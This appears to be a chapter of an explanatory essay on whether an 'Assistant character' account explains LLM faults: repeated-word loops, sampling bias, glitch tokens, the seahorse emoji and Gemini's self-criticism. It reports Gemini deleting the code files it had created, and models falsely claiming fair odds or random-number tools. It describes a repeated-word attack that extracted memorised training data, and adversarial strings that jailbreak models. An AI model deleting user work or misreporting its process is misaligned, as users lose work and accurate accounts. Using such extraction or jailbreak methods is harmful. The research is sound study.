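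Post-training had made this text harder to extract without removing it. The researchers gave models 1,000 of the longest passages, each without its last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5 per cent of them correctly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model with less training as a chatbot, completed 75 per cent.

Nasr and colleagues discovered the fault on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They wrote that it was specific to this model and didn't appear in the other commercial models they had tried. They didn't report what OpenAI changed in the meantime, so it's unclear from their paper whether the company altered the model or only blocked such requests.

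### Mistaking a repeated word for the start of a text

Prompts to repeat one common noun produced memorised text 164 times as often as prompts to repeat one common verb. Prompts to repeat a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens never produced any. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose probabilities the researchers could see, the chance that the model would repeat a one-token word again fell from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent after about 250 copies. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent for thousands of copies, as expected from the work on loops.

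Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long run of one token resembles the marker that separates documents in training. A network learns to ignore everything before that marker. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) looked for a mechanism inside four open models.

The analysis starts from a known oddity called an attention sink. Attention steps in many layers give the first token of a text far more weight than its meaning warrants, apparently because it is a harmless place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. To do this, the network has to detect which token came first. In Llama 2, the first layer mostly attends to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, which gives it a distinctive pattern. A few neurons in the next layer respond to that pattern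 by making the token's activations very large, and later layers attend to it heavily as a result.

Repetition defeats this method of recognition. In simplified form, the output of an attention step is a weighted average:

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where Σⱼ *a*ⱼ = 1

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from token *j* and *a*ⱼ is its share of the attention. For the first token, the output is its own *v*. If a text consists of one token repeated, every *v*ⱼ in the first layer is the same, so the average is again *v*, whatever the shares are. A request at the start of the text adds other values, but their influence fades as the number of copies grows. If every token got equal attention, a request of ten tokens followed by 990 copies would contribute only 1 per cent. The first layer's attention output for the latest copy is then almost the same as if that token had started a new text.

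Setting off the circuit took about 450 copies in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Switching off the responsible neurons shrank the oversized activations. Yona and colleagues wrote a patch that holds such a neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word as requested, and scores on five standard tests changed by less than two percentage points.

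This explains fairly well why some open models fail to keep repeating a word. It also suggests why words of several tokens are less likely to cause the failure, since alternating tokens give the first layer a mixture of values that usually won't match any single token. But it doesn't explain why some words don't activate the circuit in Llama 2, or why the first layer's behaviour was specific to that model. It also doesn't explain why ChatGPT often failed after fewer than 200 copies, sooner than any of the four open models, and nobody outside OpenAI could check its neurons.

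Above all, the mechanism doesn't explain why memorised text comes out. A network that seems to be at the start of a new document could write any document. Yona and colleagues give an example in which the open model Pythia wrote a paragraph about 3D printing that resembles one on a website in its training data. But the wording differs, so the paragraph would fail the test Nasr and colleagues used.

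### Boredom, defiance and the three-part test

Both faults resemble human behavior that we might explain by character. A person who writes the same sentence a hundred times might be obsessed or distressed, particularly if the sentence is self-critical, as in some of Gemini's loops. A person who stops repeating a word might be bored or defiant.

Exact loops meet all three conditions for an abstraction leak. A well-read assistant would not keep repeating a sentence until it ran out of space, but the logits and sampling settings do predict this behaviour. Chen and Wang used the gaps between line breaks, colons and similar marks to predict which loops could survive DRY, and all 199 loops that survived in free writing by six models fitted the prediction. Boredom should make each further copy less likely, but each copy makes the next one more likely. Obsession fits that increase, but a recognisable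 obsession would not depend on whether a passage contains colons or semicolons.

Reasoning loops are a less clear case. People who are stuck on a hard problem also return to the same ideas, so a character description can predict the first few rounds. It does worse with the letter-pairing problem, where two models continued the same text, written in the same voice, and only one got stuck. Calling the larger model a cleverer character would explain why it made progress, but not why a higher temperature, which doesn't make a model cleverer, frees the smaller model from most of its loops.

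Describing the Assistant as bored correctly predicts that it will stop repeating the word. It does not predict which words will make it stop, because a person would find a word of two tokens just as tedious as a word of one. ChatGPT did sometimes object that repeating a word "would not be productive", as a bored or sensible assistant might, but Nasr and colleagues report this reply for words of several tokens, which never led to memorised text. Describing the Assistant as defiant does not predict which words will make it stop either, and neither description explains why it would go on to write out a stranger's email signature.

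The point at which ChatGPT stopped repeating is a good candidate for a leak, because the number of tokens in the word helps to predict it and no mood attributed to the character does. The case is stronger in the open models, where patching one neuron changes the outcome. The memorised text doesn't fit the character, but no lower-level account yet predicts when it will appear or which passage it will be.

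## What models say about randomness and what they sample

A chat model asked to flip a coin may answer "Heads!" and add that the coin was fair. A random draw did take place, because a program picks each token at random using the network's probabilities. But those probabilities need not be equal for heads and tails.

### Who flips the coin

Suppose the network gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 and "tails" 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and a temperature of *T* raises them to the power 1/*T*:

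| Setting | Odds of heads | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| *T* = 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Greedy decoding | always heads | 100% |

The model can call the coin fair at all of these settings, but no temperature brings heads down to exactly 50 per cent. Reaching 55 per cent would take a temperature of about 11, at which the model would probably sample one of the many thousands of other tokens in its vocabulary instead of either word.

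The Assistant claims to have flipped the coin, but the sampling program chose the result at random. The network's earlier activations may contain some information about the odds, but they do not include the temperature, so the Assistant cannot reliably tell how likely "tails" was.

Many choices also depend on more than one token draw. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so the first draw doesn't decide between them. A reasoning model may settle on one of them long before it writes its answer.

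### Coins, numbers and servers

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models to "flip a fair coin", at least 100 times each. The figures show how often the answer was heads:

| Model | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 93% | 89% | 80% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
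| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 80% | 81% | 74% |

The figures for GPT-4 and Qwen at a temperature of 0 are odd, since greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Van Koevering and Kleinberg warn that commercial services don't guarantee this. At temperatures above 1.5, the replies contained so much stray text that the researchers could no longer find a coin flip in them.

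Numbers show the same kind of bias. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, collected 510 numbers between 0 and 1 from ChatGPT running GPT-4, and the result was far from even. (Renda and Hopkins, who contributed equally, settled the order of their own names with a coin flip.) Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for each of several random choices 200 times:

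| Request | Favourite | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. When asked to answer A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent, it answered A all 200 times. When the percentages were swapped, it switched to B. So the percentages affected which answer the model gave, but it gave the likelier one instead of sampling in the requested proportions.

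Newer models do little better. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each distribution. Ten of the models failed on all 15. With that many samples, a test can fail a model for a small bias, but many of the biases were large. When the target was a 70 per cent chance of a 1, seven of the models were off by about 30 percentage points, as a model that always answered 1 would be.

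Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal chances, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0 per cent of the time, B 29.7 per cent, A 0.2 per cent and D 0.1 per cent. An attacker who had watched for a while could attack D and succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if the inspections were uniformly random.

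The results can also depend on the language of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 spread its choices fairly evenly when asked in English for a whole number from −10 to 10, but its answers did not vary when it was asked in Chinese. Most models in that study did well at inventing four-digit PINs, so the strength of the bias also varies by task.

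### How post-training narrows the odds

Base models are usually less biased. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 3 7B for a random digit, with reasoning off, and read the probabilities directly from the network:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (%) | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
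| Post-trained (%) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.07 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Jang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on five target distributions. They measured the error by the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(answer) − *q*(answer)|

Here *p* is how often the model should give each answer, and *q* is how often it did. A model that always answers A when the target is 70 per cent A has an error of 0.3. Post-training raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen 2.5 7B. But the post-trained Llama came closer to a 70/30 split than its base model did.

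More training does not automatically have this effect. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on trillions of tokens, mostly code, had an error of only 0.17. Jang and colleagues also took the difference between the weights of Qwen's base and post-trained models and added it back to the base model in varying amounts:

weights = base + *α* × (post-trained − base)

The error was 0.20 at *α* = 0, 0.46 at *α* = 1 and 0.52 at *α* = 1.25, a setting beyond the released model. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the change in the weights causes the narrowing.

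One explanation concerns the ratings that developers use in post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the reply a base model considered more probable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. If training rewards typical text with a weight of *α* (a different quantity from the one above) and a penalty of strength *β* holds the model close to its base version, then among equally good answers

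*P*(after) ∝ *P*(before)^γ, where γ = 1 + *α* / *β*

This has the same effect as dividing the temperature by *γ*. Zhang and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.57 from the ratings. With an invented *β* of 0.1, *γ* is 6.7, and a base model that outputs "heads" 60 per cent of the time would output it 94 per cent of the time after training. This account suits coin flips because neither answer is better, so a slight preference can decide between them.

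Ratings can't be the whole cause, since Mistral's developers describe training the model on example answers without ratings. Part of the cause may be that training scores each reply separately, so a reply of "heads" scores the same whether the model gives it half the time or every time. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping Against All Odds* that a single random draw has no right answer, and that only a large set of draws can show a bias.

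Models' stories and jokes lose variety in the same way. Asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude Sonnet 4 answered California 95 times, according to *Verbalized Sampling*. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety but training on preferences reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models that Jang and colleagues tested, the error rose at both of these training stages, so the stage responsible may depend on the model or on how researchers measure variety.

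The narrowing can also hinder later training. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding its better attempts, and *PRISM* (2026) warns that repeated versions of one attempt give the model little to learn from.

### Getting a fairer draw

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalised sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 named 20 states instead of two, and California came up only five times in 100. They also had models simulate die rolls and measured how far the results were from even, where 0 is perfectly even. The average was 0.926 for single rolls, 0.058 for a plain list of rolls and 0.027 for a list with probabilities.

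Most of that improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found little difference between verbalised sampling and asking for all the answers. On one set of questions with up to 1,000 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.2 per cent of the possible answers with verbalised sampling and 94.1 per cent without it.

A list can be evenly distributed without being random. The numbers 1 to 6 in order would score a perfect 0 on the die test. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits in one reply, the digits could repeat in a cycle of ten. To get a single unpredictable choice, a program still has to draw from the list according to the stated probabilities. Models state those probabilities well when the target distribution is known. GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe a distribution, and 0.52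 when they asked it to draw from one.

Xiao and colleagues put rejection sampling, an old statistical method, into words. To produce a 1 with a probability of 30 per cent, an ordinary program flips a fair coin to propose a 1 or a 0, and the model decides whether to keep the result. It should keep every 0 and three-sevenths of the 1s. Out of 100 proposals, that leaves about 50 zeros and 21 ones, so about 30 per cent of the kept results are ones. The process repeats until the model accepts a proposal.

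Across 101 target probabilities, the average error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. The model still has to decide at random which ones to keep, but an error in that decision has a smaller effect on the result. If the model keeps ones 10 percentage points too often, the final share of ones is 34.6 per cent, an error of under five points. The fair coin in the ordinary program also supplies much of the randomness. If the target is a fair coin, the model only has to accept every flip.

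The simplest remedy is to let the model call a random-number tool, but this can also fail. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called the standard random-number function. The results were still not random, apparently because the system started each run from the same seed, the number that determines the whole sequence. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes ignored the instruction. The larger Qwen3 models could correctly convert a random number supplied in the prompt into a choice of colour or direction, but the bias returned when models had to make up the seed themselves. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a method in which the model writes a random string and then works out its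 choice from the characters.

### Bias, false odds and false stories

A model that answers "heads" nine times out of ten is biased, but the answers alone are not false statements. The output is false if it adds that tails was just as likely, which misstates the odds, or that the model used a random-number generator when it had none, which misstates how it made the choice.

These failures can occur separately. Gemma 2 correctly said that it couldn't physically flip a coin, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg had to ask it to "simulate" a flip. It then answered heads every time at temperatures up to 1. A Llama model, by contrast, claimed at least once to be using a random-number generator, and another time reported a "bad flip (retrying)". *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, in its written reasoning about a random number, considered counting on its fingers and using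 the page number of a book it was reading.

People share the models' bias towards heads. In studies that Van Koevering and Kleinberg review, over 80 per cent of the coin sequences people imagined began with heads. People also avoided long runs and switched between heads and tails about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a real coin. Most of the models switched even more often than people did.

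People probably make the same false report, since they are poor at judging whether a sequence is random. Models can be better at judging randomness than at producing it. Xiao and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips and asked whether they matched a given probability. It judged computer-generated flips well, and often judged that its own did not match the odds it had been told to follow. In a new conversation, though, the Assistant has no record of its earlier flips to judge.

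The false account is less like human behavior, because a person may not know why 7 came to mind but would know whether they had used a machine to choose it.

A preference for heads, 7 or even 42 is therefore not an abstraction leak in itself. Nor is it so strange that a model gives the same answer in most of 200 calls. Each call starts a new conversation, so the fair comparison is with one person who forgets each question before hearing it again, and that person might well keep saying 7. (Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of landing on the side of the coin that led to a task it liked was a different bias, and also one that fits a character.)

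The effect of temperature is a leak, as it was with the question about Rwanda, because the setting changes the odds without changing the Assistant's beliefs. The effect of spacing may well be a leak too. Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 64.9 per cent of the time when it wrote the letters with spaces between them, and 38.2 per cent of the time without spaces. Removing the spaces probably wouldn't make a person go from switching more than half the time to less than half, but researchers have yet to explain why it has that effect on the model.

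At ordinary settings, the character description still works for a single coin flip or number choice, as long as the observer ignores what the Assistant says about fairness. If they guess what a person would blurt out, they will say "heads" for the flip and 7 for the number, and will usually be right.

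## Reading a personality into a technical fault

In January 2023, Matthew Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat the username " petertodd", and it replied "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" Two and a half years later, ChatGPT seemed to panic when users asked it for a seahorse emoji, and Google's Gemini called itself a disgrace when people wanted help with their code. Many readers took these replies as signs of a menacing, anxious or self-hating personality. Each case has a technical explanation, but none accounts for everything the model wrote.

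### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

*The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) describes a test of whether davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, could repeat glitch tokens at temperature 0. On a whim, Watkins added "immediately!" to the usual polite request, and the model spelled out the line about madness in hyphenated capitals. The same wording produced nothing remarkable with other glitch tokens. A later article, *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (Watkins, 2024), adds that the prompt produced this line about as often as it produced a long run of the letter "n", which doesn't suggest any personality.

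Watkins went on to try many more prompts, typically 250 times each at a temperature of 0.7. The model's poems about petertodd were mostly about death, hatred or the end of the world, though some were cheerful and others were about cryptocurrency. Watkins also asked which character from various stories and traditions was most closely related to the name:

| Source | Most common answer | Second most common |
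|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan, 30.0% | Judas Iscariot, 8.8% |
| *Harry Potter* | Voldemort, 35.6% | Albus Dumbledore, 10.0% |
| *Doctor Who* | The Master, 60.4% | The Doctor, 22.0% |
| *Star Trek* | Q, 52.4% | The Borg, 4.4% |
| Hindu deities | Shiva, 23.2% | Vishnu, 19.2% |

These figures count every reply, so the villains don't come from Watkins picking the most striking answers. But the article doesn't report how the model answered the same questions about other names, and the model may have favoured villains for those too.

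Much of the other evidence is more selective. Watkins chose the most memorable sayings and animal stories from a much larger set of outputs. Some prompts also supplied the character. One introduced " petertodd" as a deity giving an interview, and another addressed it as having elements of a dark wizard and a terrifying monster. Watkins also copied two odd lines from one reply into the next prompt, which led to some of the most extreme outputs.

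The tokens' origins explain part of the content. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traced " petertodd" to the username of a Bitcoin developer, which accounts for the poems about cryptocurrency. " Leilan", a glitch token that often appeared in replies about " petertodd", is a dragon associated with fire in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, but GPT-3 usually portrayed her as a mother or moon goddess. A likely reason is that she shares her name with Tell Leilan, the site of an ancient city in Syria whose people would have worshipped the goddess Ishtar. When text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, completed "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times, 87 per cent of the completions mentioned Mesopotamia.

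The search didn't explain why GPT-3 linked a programmer's username with villains. When Watkins asked what the deal was with " petertodd", the model often answered as though the word were "tyrant" or "antagonist", but sometimes as though it were "entitlement", "antitrust", "enthusiast" or "antidote". Spelling may have played a part, since "antidote" isn't menacing but looks a little like "antagonist".

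OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, and some replies had already changed by then. In late 2023, the original prompt produced a garbled loop beginning "Nothing is faire now" instead of the line about madness. Another glitch token, made up mostly of question marks, produced the same insult every time in early 2023, but in only about 3 per cent of runs by the end of the year. In the rest, the model repeated the token. Researchers can still analyse the outputs Watkins saved, but they can't run new comparisons on those models or examine the token's embedding, which OpenAI has not released.

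### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. *Seahorse Benchmark* traces its origin to a post of 6 September 2025 that showed ChatGPT failing to recognise that the emoji does not exist. In one exchange, GPT-5 produced a unicorn, then a dragon, a shrimp, a horse and a jellyfish, with repeated assurances that the next one would be right.

Journalists described this fault in terms of character. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* called the chatbot "very keen" to find a definitive answer when it could have admitted it didn't know. Futurism described it as sycophantic and willing to bend the truth to satisfy the user.

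Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, investigated the loop with the logit lens, which turns activations from earlier layers into next-token predictions. Sandoval used the same method with 9.11 and 9.8. A summary by nyxt says models including GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrongly answered that a seahorse emoji exists. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes the technical explanation and credits it to Brian Huang. To write an emoji, a network has to produce final activations that match that emoji's row in the output table. For a seahorse, it combines "seahorse" with "emoji", but the table has no row for that combination, so a different emoji gets the highest logit.

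In an invented example, three numbers stand for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji", and the network's final activations are (1, 1, 1). Multiplying these by each row and adding up gives the logits:

| Emoji | Row | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Horse | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Car | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Seahorse, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

The program therefore usually picks a fish or a horse. (Real networks use thousands of numbers, and some emoji take several tokens.) The network can process the horse as a horse only after the program has added it to the text. A correction is then a likely continuation, but the next attempt starts from the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji" and fails in the same way.

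The belief that the emoji exists is an ordinary mistake. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's observation that many people share it, and that it is a reasonable guess because Unicode includes so many other sea animals. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018. A person who believed in it would search the emoji keyboard, fail to find it and give up. They would be unlikely to send a horse instead by mistake, so the wrong emoji is a good candidate for an abstraction leak. The corrections are what a conscientious speaker would write on noticing the mistake.

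### Gemini's self-criticism

Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* describes a screenshot from June 2025 in which Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted. Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic about fixing a coding bug* describes a longer case. After repeated failures, Gemini wrote that it would have "a complete and total mental breakdown". It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually all possible and impossible universes, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

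TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* includes a post from a user who was starting to worry about "AI welfare". On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug" and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

A loop explains the 86 copies well, because each copy makes the next more likely. It also helps explain the escalating list, in which "I am a disgrace to" stayed the same and only the ending changed. But a loop can repeat any sentence. When Claude Opus 5 got stuck, it wrote "Done." and "Final." many times without condemning itself. Google gave no further details, so outsiders don't know why Gemini's loops were so self-critical.

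Android Authority asked Gemini about these replies and got the answer that Gemini had no feelings or sense of self. This answer is weak evidence either way, because the model has no access in a new conversation to what happened in the earlier ones, and post-training influences a model's descriptions of itself.

### Why people see a character

People attribute minds to things much simpler than language models. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Viewers in one group only had to write down what happened. Nearly all of them described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and told stories about fights and escapes.

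ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, produced a similar reaction with words. It imitated a therapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feelings because of what it writes is called the ELIZA effect. Gemini's replies are more likely to produce this effect than ELIZA's were, because they are in the first person and use the words people use for despair.

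Selective sharing makes the impression stronger. Few people post a screenshot of a chatbot failing to fix a bug and politely saying so. Suppose one coding session in 100,000 ends in self-condemnation. A million sessions a day would then produce ten striking screenshots, and someone who saw only those might think the model was constantly in distress. The insult from GPT-3 shows the same problem with real figures. The model produced it every time in early 2023 and in 3 per cent of runs at the end of the year, but a screenshot of it would have looked the same.

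### What fills the gap

A technical fault can explain why a model failed to produce the expected output without explaining what it produced instead. Missing information about the letters in " petertodd" explains why GPT-3 couldn't copy the name, but not why it wrote what it did rather than, say, a passage about gardening. After a fault, the network still has to continue the text, and it has learned to do so by writing in the voices of many different characters.

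This makes the character description useful even in a case that began as a fault. After a long run of failed fixes and apologies, Gemini's conversation resembled one with a despairing programmer, who might well give up and delete the project. Someone who knew only that Gemini had a looping bug would not have predicted the deletion, but would have been better at predicting the 86 identical sentences than someone relying on the character description.

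In a 2024 article, Watkins suggests that GPT-3 learned archetypes from human culture, among them a dark trickster and a great mother goddess, and that the embeddings of the tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" happened to point towards them. Watkins calls this hypothesis "admittedly vague" and wonders whether it is a case of pareidolia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns where there are none. The tokens plausibly had learned associations, but testing whether those associations amount to archetypes would require GPT-3's embeddings.

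### Tests that separate the two readings

Researchers can rule out selective reporting by fixing the prompts, temperature and number of runs in advance, and then publishing every output. They also need enough runs, because even with 250 runs, chance alone can move a figure of 30 per cent by about six points either way.

A second test is to replace the suspicious token with similar ones. Watkins did this with text-davinci-003 for two questions. One asked what you get when you cross " petertodd" with language, and the other what you get if you let it steer human civilisation. The table shows roughly how many replies mentioned AI (or, for the second question, AI or computer algorithms):

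| Name in the prompt | Crossed with language | Steering civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| petertodd | 35% | almost 60% |
| gmaxwell | 6% | 4% |
| petertogg | 4% | 4% |

Almost a quarter of the replies about " petertodd" steering civilisation mentioned Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics, and none of the replies about "petertogg" or " gmaxwell" did. "petertogg" is an invented name that looks almost the same as " petertodd", while " gmaxwell" is a glitch token from another Bitcoin developer's username. The link with AI therefore doesn't come from the look of the name, and it isn't common to all glitch tokens or all Bitcoin developers. The difference is good evidence of a specific association, although a comparison with dozens of glitch tokens would show how unusual it is.

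Testing other models can show whether a personality belongs to the token or to one network. The personality varied even within GPT-3. When asked for characters related to " petertodd", text-davinci-003 gave the biblical priest Melchizedek and the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars*, neither of whom is a villain. In *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, Watkins (2024) tested three smaller models with the same vocabulary. They mostly described " petertodd" as a leader or an ordinary man and only sometimes as a villain, although a request for associated words produced more disturbing ones. The main prompts called the two names "archetypes", which invited mythological answers. Watkins used chatbots to find the themes, one of which concluded that GPT-J had no completely stable conception of either name.

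The most direct test is to change only the suspected component. OpenAI may have done something close to this by accident. On 14 February 2023, ChatGPT stopped writing strange poems about " petertodd" and began praising a Bitcoin developer. Watkins first took this for a deliberate repair, but now thinks OpenAI had switched to a model with a larger vocabulary, which splits the name into ordinary tokens. Watkins had also used GPT-3 to generate thousands of pages of interviews with " Leilan". When the same program ran on GPT-3.5, which has a different vocabulary, the character "noticeably disintegrated". The prompt still described Leilan as a goddess, so the token had probably contributed to the character. But the models also differed in other ways, and a cleaner test would split the name differently within a single model.

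In the seahorse case, researchers could weaken the "seahorse" part of the activations and check whether the choice of wrong emoji changes as the explanation predicts. They could also ask models for something else that doesn't exist and that the models don't believe exists. If the loop comes from eagerness to please, it should appear there too.

Researchers could take a Gemini conversation that ended in self-condemnation and replace every apology with a neutral report that the code had failed again. If the model then kept repeating the neutral report, the fault would not depend on a self-critical character. If the self-criticism returned, and more often than in other models given the same text, it would be fair to call it a trait of Gemini.

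## Whether the character or the model behind it made the mistake

Marks and colleagues accept that assistants make mistakes no person would make, but don't think these refute the persona selection model. In their theory, the network is something like an author and the Assistant is its character. A strange answer from the Assistant may only show that the author wrote the character badly, as a novelist who knows no chemistry might write an unconvincing chemist.

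The defence is reasonable, but it could make the theory impossible to refute, because a defender could blame the author for any failed prediction.

### Three explanations of a false line

Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations:

1. The author knows the right figure and wants the character to get it wrong.
2. The author wants the character to get it right but can't write the line any better, perhaps because the author also believes that water boils at 50°C.
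3. The line is not the author's best attempt at what the character would say. For example, the digits in the book might carry a coded message to its readers.

They argue that only the third explanation would count against their theory, because in the other two the author is still writing the character. They think the first or second fits typical mistakes better, including the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. They think the network probably doesn't know how many r's are in "strawberry".

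A network can also make a mistake when it has the knowledge it needs. The small models that Datta and colleagues studied could compute the right count and then lose it in their last layers. This kind of error still fits the second explanation, but teaching the network to spell would not prevent it.

### "No", although 3 + 5 = 8

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning on, whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the equation was correct. It began its reply with "No" and called the equation incorrect. In the next sentence it reversed itself and apologised for the confusion, and it ended by confirming that the equation is true.

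Marks and colleagues attribute this contradiction to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Because people rarely contradict themselves about such simple facts, they consider whether the network was simulating a plausible person at all. Their best guess is that it was trying to, but had conflicting ideas of the Assistant. It may have learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, and also that the Assistant says "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. Trying to follow both ideas might have made its answers incoherent.

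A simpler explanation is that the network is biased towards the token "No" at the start of such answers, much as some models are biased towards the letter "A" in multiple-choice tests. Asking for "true" or "false" instead would help to distinguish this bias from a character's suspicion of a trick. A suspicious character should be just as ready to say "false", whereas a bias towards one token should disappear. If it did disappear, the original "No" would be a good candidate for an abstraction leak.

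### The drunk author

Marks and colleagues suggest that a meaningless string can make a model comply with harmful requests by impairing the network that produces the Assistant character, much as drink impairs an author. If so, the string should also worsen the model's arithmetic or its portrayal of other characters, such as a pirate. If the string instead makes the network represent the Assistant as more willing to comply, the model's arithmetic should be unaffected.

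Their own account of the mechanism doesn't fit the comparison to drunkenness well. The string only has to make the reply open with a word such as "Sure", and the network continues consistently from there. This seems more like a sober author writing a fluent, coherent chapter from a first line that someone else wrote.

### The argument in four premises

The defence can be set out like this:

1. The Assistant's lines are the network's attempts to write what the Assistant would say.
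2. The network has limited knowledge and skill, and it has bugs.
3. An author with such limits sometimes writes lines that don't suit the character.
4. The odd mistakes come from these limits and not from some other purpose.

Therefore the odd mistakes don't count against the theory.

The second premise is hard to deny, because a network that receives a nearly meaningless list of numbers in place of " SolidGoldMagikarp" can't copy the name, no matter which character it is writing.

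The first premise depends on what "attempt" means. A human author can tell you what a line was supposed to convey. If a network's "attempt" means only that training rewarded suitable lines, the word adds no prediction, because that is equally true of the network's least suitable lines. The word does add a prediction if something inside the network represents what the Assistant ought to say and normally determines the output. Researchers could then look for that representation when the output goes wrong. Yuchi and colleagues took a step in this direction with a probe that identified the larger number far more often than the model's answers did. But this result shows only that the information was present, not that the network was using it to work out the Assistant's answer.

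The first premise also has exceptions. Marks and colleagues state that their theory doesn't require models to always stay in character. In their view, after ChatGPT repeated a word many times, the Assistant "broke down" and the network went back to writing plausible text. A defender can therefore classify an odd output as either a poor portrayal or a break in character, and neither would contradict the theory.

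The third premise is true. A novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will make the same mistake with every character who ought to know better. So when the network plays another character, an error should persist if it comes from the network's limits and disappear if it belongs to the Assistant.

The fourth premise is the weakest. With glitch tokens, the weights provide separate evidence of a limit, and Land and Bartolo used the weights to identify in advance which tokens were likely to cause failures. In the 3 + 5 case, Haiku had just done the sum correctly, so the supposed limit is an inability to reconcile two ideas about the Assistant. The only evidence for that inability is the odd reply it is supposed to explain.

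### What could count against the theory

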